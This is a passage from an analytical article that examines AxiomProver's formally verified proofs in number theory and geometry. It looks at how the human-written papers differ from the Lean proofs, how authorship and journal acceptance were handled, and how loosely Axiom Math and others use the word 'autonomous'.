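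The end of the printed proof shows how much they can leave out. The argument needs the limit $\sqrt X/(\log X)^\alpha$ to grow as $X$ grows, which it does only once $X$ is above $e^{2\alpha}$. Chen and colleagues deal with the primes below that point in one sentence, by making the constant in the theorem bigger. (For $\alpha=0.6$, these primes are just 2 and 3.)

A few lines later they need the product $P$ of the numerators to satisfy $\log P\ge m\log m$, and they note that this holds once $m$ passes some fixed number. They don't give the number, though their inequality shows that 73 is enough. Lean would also accept an unspecified number, but only with a proof that one exists. The phrases "large enough" and "sufficiently large" occur four times in this part of the paper, and a Lean proof has to justify each of these steps.

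A number theorist could have written the printed proof by standard methods without reading most of the Lean file, so it may not be a translation. The paper describes what a writer has to do in general, but doesn't identify which printed lemmas came from the Lean file. The printed proof is therefore not a reliable record of how AxiomProver reached the result.

The printed and formal proofs of Fel's conjecture are probably closer to each other, but the printed one is still structured for readers. Chen and colleagues define the series $A(t)$ and $B(t)$ early on, so several later lemmas need only a line or two of proof. They credit AxiomProver with the argument as a whole rather than line by line.

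Writing for people can also introduce mistakes. The kernel never checked the passages containing the wrong sign in the Fel paper, the series in the dead-ends appendix that stops one term short, and the congruence that doesn't need the theorem on primes. None of these mistakes damages a main result.

### What people added

People supplemented the proof of Fel's conjecture with the history of the problem, the connection with Ramanujan's work, and worked examples with a hand-written script to check them. Ono very likely had a large part in the passage on Ramanujan. Two of the 12 references are papers he co-wrote on closely related functions, one of them with Fel.

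The additions matter most in the paper on primes. Number theorists care about the numerators of Bernoulli numbers mainly because of what they determine elsewhere in mathematics. The prime 691, which divides the numerator of $B_{12}$, appears in all of the applications.

The main application is to the class group. Herbrand proved that if $p$ does not divide the numerator of $B_{2k}$, the odd piece of the class group with number $p-2k$ is trivial. Ribet proved the converse, so for the prime 691, piece 679 is not trivial. The authors then use what Axiom Math calls Leopoldt's "mirror" theorem, by which the even piece with number $2k$ is trivial whenever the matching odd piece is. With this step, the theorem about fractions gives a partial result on the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture.

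Chen and colleagues also draw conclusions about p-adic L-functions. Each even index $2k$ in the test has its own p-adic L-function. If $p$ does not divide the numerator of $B_{2k}$, then $p$ divides none of the function's values, so the function is never zero.

The application to modular forms concerns congruences like one that Ramanujan made famous. His tau function $\tau(n)$ gives the coefficients of a particular modular form, and $\tau(n)$ always leaves the same remainder when divided by 691 as the sum of the 11th powers of the divisors of $n$. For $n=2$, the two numbers are −24 and 2,049, which differ by 2,073, or three times 691. A congruence of this type can occur only when the prime divides the numerator of the corresponding Bernoulli number, so a prime that passes the partial test has no such congruences in the range the test covers.

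The K-groups of the integers are an infinite sequence of groups that carry arithmetic information and are hard to calculate. The size of $K_{4k-2}$ is the numerator of $B_{2k}/4k$, sometimes doubled. For example, $K_{22}$ has 691 elements. If $p$ passes the test, none of these $K_{4k-2}$ in the covered range has an element of order $p$.

A specialist would know most of these links, and they follow quickly once the bound is available, but people had to decide which ones to include in the paper. Ono may have written the part on modular forms, since they are close to his field and the reference list includes his 2004 book on them.

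In the paper on k-differentials, people supplied the entire geometric setting. Of the 19 works in the revised reference list, 14 are on geometry, and Dawei Chen wrote or co-wrote four of them. Only two, articles from 1867 and 2000, cover the classical facts about Jacobi symbols, and it is unclear whether AxiomProver or a person found them. A person probably also noticed that Jacobi symbols shorten the final formula for spin parity, since AxiomProver had no geometry to work with.

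Dawei Chen, who knew the geometry better than anyone else on the project, helped with this write-up. Briefly's *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems* quotes a news report that he "worked with Axiom to write up the proof".

### The author lists

Three of the papers, on Fel's conjecture, dead ends and primes, have only Axiom staff as authors, grouped as mathematical contributors, engineering contributors and principal investigators. Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, Seewoo Lee, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang are the mathematical contributors on all three.

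The paper on k-differentials also has five authors, with Dawei Chen in place of Lee. It has no such labels, and the engineers appear only in the acknowledgements. The same company used the same system in the same month, so the difference probably reflects custom more than what the engineers did. Pure mathematicians usually reserve authorship for people who contributed to the mathematics, while large AI projects usually also credit the people who built the system as authors.

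The journal version of the Fel paper may have dropped the engineers and principal investigators from the author list. Ono's publication list credits the article, by Chen and colleagues, to only the five mathematical contributors, but Ono may have shortened the entry.

AxiomProver is not an author of any of the papers. Academic publishing usually doesn't allow software to be an author, because it can't answer for the work. This makes the wording awkward. The abstract of the Fel paper begins its account of the proof with "We prove Fel's conjecture" and soon afterwards credits AxiomProver with producing the argument automatically. The abstract of the k-differentials paper also says "we prove" and then attributes the proof to the system. A reader who stopped at the author list or the first "we" would give people too much credit for these proofs.

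It is just as easy to give the machine too much credit. Axiom Math put "a proof written by a machine" under the title of its post on primes. That describes the Lean proof, but people wrote the proof that most mathematicians will read.

The wording is still unsettled in Axiom's later work. The company's list of selected publications has nine entries with descriptions from September and October 2026. In most of them, Axiom credits its staff or the company with proving the theorem and AxiomProver with formalizing it. In the entry on the Collatz conjecture, Axiom credits Kenny Lau at the start with sharpening an earlier theorem, but says at the end that AxiomProver developed the same improvement "autonomously". Both can be true if Lau set the task and wrote the paper, but Axiom doesn't explain how the two statements fit together.

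Job titles don't reliably show who did the mathematics either. Finding a counterexample is mathematics, and in another entry Axiom Math reports that its engineers found counterexamples to a claim in a published proof about finite simple groups while formalizing it.

### What the labels say about Ono

The labels show that Axiom counted Ono and four others as mathematicians on the three in-house papers. They don't show which work was his, or who proposed a problem, wrote the LaTeX file, compared the formal statement with the original or drafted a given page. The names are in alphabetical order, as is normal in mathematics, so his place in the list has no meaning.

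Ono brought the Chen–Gendron conjecture to the company. He does not write code, so his colleagues probably did most of the work with the Lean files, though this is only a guess. His role in the dead-ends paper is the least clear.

The papers are much more precise about which files AxiomProver received and returned than about how the human authors divided the work among themselves. Some journals ask authors for a short statement of who did what, which would have settled most of these questions.

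### Which papers reached journals

In May 2026, Axiom told Axios that journals had accepted five articles, all written by humans and based on its system's proofs. The company had others under review, eight posted as preprints, and six in preparation. Axios did not name the journals or the articles.

At least two of the five must have accepted something other than the February papers. Axiom dropped its plans to publish the dead-ends paper in a journal after learning of Mirsky's result, so only three of the four could have been accepted.

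According to Ono's publication list, the article on Fel's conjecture by Chen and colleagues is in volume 224 (2026) of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*. The journal was a natural choice because it had published the article's predecessor, Ono's paper with Fel and Amdeberhan, in volume 218. Ono's list included the new article by 25 June, less than five months after Axiom posted the preprint. That is quick for a mathematics journal, where refereeing alone can take most of a year, although a short paper with a complete Lean proof should be easier to referee than most.

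Axiom Math's post on the theorem about primes has a "Journal" link, so the paper has probably been accepted too, but the post doesn't name the journal or give a date. *Infinitely Rare*, the company's post on a later paper about how rarely Ramanujan's tau function takes a prime value, has the same kind of link, so that paper may also have been accepted.

The evidence is weaker for the k-differentials paper. Its authors thank a referee in the July revision, so a journal had at least sent it out for review. That doesn't show that the journal accepted the paper, or that it was one of the five Axiom had counted two months earlier.

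Unlike Lean, a referee judges whether a result is new and interesting enough for the journal, and whether the written argument makes sense to another mathematician. Referees can miss an old result, as could easily have happened with Mirsky's. The referees also didn't see the runs, so acceptance lends little support to Axiom's account of what the system did without help.

Ono told Axios that, to the company's knowledge, it was the first to bring this combination of a conventional paper and a formal proof into journals "in this explicit way". That qualifier matters because mathematicians had paired journal articles with Lean proofs before. In 2023, for example, Terence Tao and many volunteers formalized a proof of Marton's conjecture, a problem about sets of numbers with few different sums, before the article came out in the *Annals of Mathematics*. People had found that proof and written most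 of the Lean code themselves, whereas Axiom's AI system supplied the formal proof and people wrote the article afterwards.

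## What Axiom meant by autonomous

Axiom used "autonomous" only for what happens during a run, so people could do any amount of work before and after it. Axiom stated this limit, but some of its phrases make it easy to miss.

### Axiom's own words

Axiom's boldest phrase, "Zero human involvement", is in its blog post on Fel's conjecture. The next sentence limits the phrase to the period "After kickoff", when people gave no hints, added no lemmas by hand and did not patch the Lean proof. Axiom also listed what people had supplied, and called the post "not a sweeping claim about automating research". The whole paragraph gives a fair idea of the claim.

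In the paper on primes, Chen and colleagues write that "No human assistance was provided", referring to the main run and not the extra experiments. In the dead-ends paper, Chen and colleagues say that the system found the density formula "without any further input", meaning nothing beyond the question people had written.

The k-differentials paper uses "autonomously" for two phases of the work. In the July revision, Chen and colleagues say that the system "was run fully autonomously" and that it received no feedback, hints or corrections while it produced problem.lean and solution.lean. Those two files cover only Lemma 2.5. Elsewhere they say that AxiomProver "autonomously discovered" the link with Jacobi symbols, which came from the earlier discovery phase. They don't say whether anyone replied to the system or restarted it during that phase.

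In May 2026, Ono told Axios about autonomous runs of roughly 24 hours. The article doesn't name the problems, so his remark may not apply to any of the four February results.

### The claim as an argument

Together these statements make an argument with three premises:

1. People gave AxiomProver a self-contained statement of the problem and no help with the proof.
2. Nobody intervened while the system was working.
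3. Lean accepted the output.

Axiom concludes that the formal proof is the system's own work. Outsiders can read the statements people supplied and rerun Lean's check, but they have almost no way to confirm that nobody intervened. Lean's check is the best-supported part of the argument, but it has the least bearing on the conclusion because Lean's kernel would accept the same proof if a person had typed it.

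### What people supplied

Chen and colleagues describe the definitions in the input for Fel's conjecture as "self-contained". A self-contained statement is a form of help, though the word suggests that people gave the system very little. Axiom itself makes this point when it explains that research differs from competition mathematics because a research problem is often inseparable from the definitions, notation and context around it. For Fel's conjecture, people had separated the problem from this surrounding material before the run began.

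The posted input is also only the version that worked. If a run fails because one definition is awkward to handle in Lean, a person might rewrite the definition and start again. The second run would be autonomous in Axiom's sense, since nobody intervened after it started, but the person would still have steered the system by editing its input between runs.

There is no evidence that this happened with any of the February results. But Axiom did vary the input on at least one problem, in the extra experiments on primes. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the main run was the first attempt.

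### What happened during the run

Outsiders mostly have to take Axiom's word that no person contributed to the proof while AxiomProver was working. A finished Lean file contains no record of how it was written, so a lemma that a person added halfway through would look like any other.

The file for the theorem on primes offers weak, indirect support for Axiom's account. In it, AxiomProver proved the whole von Staudt–Clausen theorem, although a cruder bound was enough. A mathematician who was helping would probably have pointed this out.

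The mathematicians who commented on drafts can judge the mathematics, but there is no sign that any of them watched AxiomProver run, so their comments are limited evidence of how autonomously it worked. Ken Ribet, for example, was one of three people who commented on an earlier version of the paper on primes, which uses a theorem of his.

Human expertise can also enter through the system itself. Ono advised Axiom's engineers, and the papers don't describe AxiomProver's design. It might contain general instructions that suit number theory particularly well, so a run without hints could still benefit from human expertise. The word "autonomous" can still apply, since every AI system has builders, but the results may not show how well the system would do in a field its builders know less about.

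An earlier case received more public scrutiny, in an open thread on a website devoted to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system solved one of them. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean system. Aristotle's input was based on an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. After a further answer from GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof on 6 January, and the paper treats autonomy as confirmed from then on.

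The thread also drew people who look for older proofs. One of them, KoishiChan, had often found earlier literature on problems that AI had supposedly solved, but none turned up this time. For the dead-ends result, Axiom learned of earlier work only after posting the paper, when Soundararajan told the authors about Mirsky.

"Autonomous" was used loosely in the Erdős case too, since one AI system's answer had to be given to another as input. But outsiders could see what happened in the thread, while Axiom published nothing comparable about its runs.

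### Attempts, failures and cost

The February papers don't give the number of runs, the problems AxiomProver failed on, or the computing cost. Ono's figure of 24 hours doesn't show how much hardware was running.

The number of runs matters because a system that usually fails can still find a proof if it is run enough times. If AxiomProver had a 5% chance of proving a theorem in one run, 20 independent runs would produce at least one proof about 64% of the time. The posted files would look the same as those from a system that succeeds on every run.

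Even if the system needed many attempts, the successful proof would still be its own. Lean can even identify that proof, which people would otherwise have to do. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, for instance, writes proofs in ordinary language, so human experts had to evaluate its results on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct".

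AxiomProver wrote its own formal statements, so Lean could have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem. A person would then have had to notice the error and discard the run. Choosing among runs could therefore have involved some human judgment, but whether it did is not stated in the papers.

Another Google DeepMind study, from 2026, is a useful contrast. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a system called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open Erdős problems, and it resolved nine (about 2.5%). For individual problems, they also published success rates over ten attempts and the cost of the successful ones. This allowed *h1* (2026), a paper on another prover, to make a direct comparison.

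The study also tested a much simpler system that just alternates between generating a proof and checking it in Lean. According to *Eureka* (2026), which describes a free Lean proving service, the simple system matched all nine successes but cost more on the hardest problems. This comparison gives readers a rough idea of how much the more elaborate design helped. Nobody outside Axiom can say how much of AxiomProver's performance comes from its special design and how much from the underlying language model.

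*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) goes further by fixing the problems in advance. It reports a test of five AI models on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other models none, so a success cost roughly $10,000 on average. Additional attempts brought the number resolved to five. Two of the conjectures were resolved in only one of three attempts, so a single success or failure is fairly weak evidence of what a system can do.

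None of these rates can be applied to AxiomProver. Axiom picked its problems partly because they looked feasible, so its success rate could have been much higher than 2.5%. A reported denominator can also mislead. The 6.5% of Aletheia's graded solutions amounts to 13, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving only four of the 700 autonomously. Still, readers can debate what these figures mean, whereas Axiom gave no comparable figures.

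### What outsiders can rerun

Axiom answers many of these doubts in its post on Fel's conjecture. The inputs are public, and the proof is formally verified, so its reliability doesn't depend on trusting the model. Axiom calls the result an object that others can "inspect, rerun, and build on".

This argument works as a defense of the theorem. If the formal statement is faithful, Fel's conjecture is true regardless of how many runs AxiomProver needed or whether anyone helped. But "Zero human involvement" is a claim about who deserves the credit, and the argument doesn't settle that.

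Outsiders can rerun Lean on the finished proof, as wal.sh did with the Chen–Gendron lemma, but they can't repeat the search that found the proof, because AxiomProver is, according to the post, an in-house system. Anyone could give the same three input files to a different AI system, but that would test the other system, not AxiomProver. It also wouldn't reliably show how hard the problem is, because the proofs have been public since February and a newer model may have trained on them.

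Records of the runs would help much more. *Eureka* makes all its recorded runs available on request, and its cost figure of $0.17 per problem on a set of Putnam problems includes every failed attempt. Similar records from Axiom would show what went into each February run and when. Readers would still have to trust that the records were complete, but that takes less trust than accepting a one-sentence assurance. For the discovery phase of the Chen–Gendron work, even the input and output files would be an improvement, since Axiom posted neither.

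### How other authors use the word

Some outsiders have accepted Axiom's description. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Fel's conjecture among the open problems that AxiomProver "solved and formalized". It then describes projects with "greater human involvement", including one in which a single mathematician guided an AI system for ten days. This is a short passage in a survey of earlier work, so it probably relies on Axiom's own paper and isn't independent confirmation.

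Published comments from mathematicians on this question are hard to find. The Lean users who discussed Fel's conjecture argued mainly about how difficult and important it was. Some of them suspected the problem was easy, but that could be true even if the system worked alone.

Other research groups use "autonomous" for quite different tasks. *LeanMarathon* presents a system that formalized seven main theorems from two research papers in Lean. It did this in three runs, which its developers call autonomous, and produced about 27,000 lines of code. That is far more Lean than AxiomProver wrote for any of the February results, but the system translated existing proofs, while AxiomProver also had to find the proof of Fel's conjecture.

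### Placing the four results on a scale

Two scales published in 2026 help describe the differences. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, has five levels, from no AI to fully autonomous research loops. At level 3, "Collaborator", a person describes a task, the AI works on it and revises its attempts, and the person reviews the output and assigns the next task.

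This fits the February work well, and the Chen–Gendron conjecture is almost a textbook example. People posed the conjecture, studied AxiomProver's output, and then assigned Lemma 2.5 as a new task. The other three results needed only one main task each.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on how much people intervene. Three of them matter here:

- At level 2, the AI handles several connected tasks, but people still do much of the selecting, approving and passing on of information.
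- At level 3, it works in a closed loop on a question that people have fixed.
- At level 5, it also identifies important problems and develops new concepts and methods without human intervention.

The scale was written for laboratory experiments, so it fits mathematics only loosely. If trying a proof and checking it in Lean counts as an experiment, a single AxiomProver run is at about level 3. Each project as a whole is closer to level 2, because people selected the problem, prepared the input and decided what to do with the output. This difference accounts for much of the confusion, because Axiom's statements describe the run, while a headline such as "AI solves open problem" seems to describe the project.

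None of the four results is near level 5, because people chose every problem. The same limit applies to the tests on Erdős's problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that it measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems.

The scale explicitly doesn't measure intelligence or scientific merit, so a higher level doesn't mean better mathematics. For example, of the February results, the Chen–Gendron work involved the most back-and-forth with people and also produced the cleverest idea.

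### How Axiom described later work

Axiom defined the term more precisely in April 2026. In an appendix to *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models*, "autonomously" means that AxiomProver produced its Lean files from the inputs "without further mathematical intervention in the proof script". The authors add that they did not write or repair the proofs line by line. This definition covers the proof script but still allows people to restart a run or change the input.

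Each task was autonomous, but the same appendix shows that people decided the order of the tasks and what to carry over between them. AxiomProver first proved one theorem while the authors were still settling the statements of the other two. They then gave it those two as a second task, with its own Lean proof of the first theorem among the input files.

The paper's abstract is less precise than the appendix. It describes the theorems as "autonomously produced and formalized", which sounds as if AxiomProver thought of them, but the authors did. "The proofs were autonomously produced" would have matched the appendix better.

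Later that month, Axiom applied the word to a run with much more input. Angdinata, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ABC Implies That Ramanujan's Tau Function Misses Almost All Primes*, gave AxiomProver the statements to prove and the source files of three earlier papers. They also told it to assume, whenever necessary, the abc conjecture, an unproved claim about the prime factors of numbers that satisfy $a+b=c$, and a proposition from one of the three papers, by a mathematician named Xiong. They write that the system then proved the results "autonomously". That is consistent with the April definition, because all of this help came before the run. But it is far more help than the system had in the main run for February's theorem on primes, which started with only the statement.

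A person also made that paper's main theorem much stronger. The theorem limits how many primes up to $X$ can be values of the tau function, ignoring signs. The first version had a bound of order $X^{9/10}\log X$. Xiong read the draft and pointed out that one exponent could be smaller, which reduced the bound to order $X^{13/22}$. For $X$ equal to a trillion, and ignoring constant factors, the bound drops from about 1.7 trillion, which is no restriction, to about 12 million.

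Andrew Granville, a number theorist outside the company, writes in *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* that AxiomProver, which translated one of his proofs into Lean, "autonomously sharpened" some of his inequalities. One of these applies to four polynomials of equal degree that add up to zero, and limits their degree by counting the points where any of them vanish. AxiomProver found that some kinds of points could count for less. In the appendix, Ono and Jujian Zhang describe this as a case-by-case analysis "that a mathematician could have carried out". The current version of Granville's paper has a more general inequality that includes this one as a special case.

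AxiomProver seems to have had more freedom to choose what to prove in another task for the same paper. Granville had suggested studying a particular equation. People gave the system his manuscript and a task file, and it returned a theorem and a corollary about the equation, with Lean proofs. The system never had that much freedom in February, except perhaps in the extra experiments on primes.

By October 2026, Axiom was describing different projects in different terms in its list of publications. It used "autonomously" for the Collatz result, but said that a proof of a conjecture by Bachmann and van Ittersum about polynomials in three variables took "weeks of human–AI collaboration". In several entries from September, it also noted that the Lean proofs assume results from the existing literature.

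People were involved in the work on the classification of finite simple groups even "after kickoff". Axiom credits its staff with directing the AI agents. The published proof had problems along the way, including 34 departures from the literature that Axiom considered noteworthy, and the company discussed the list of errors with several of the experts whose work the classification rests on.
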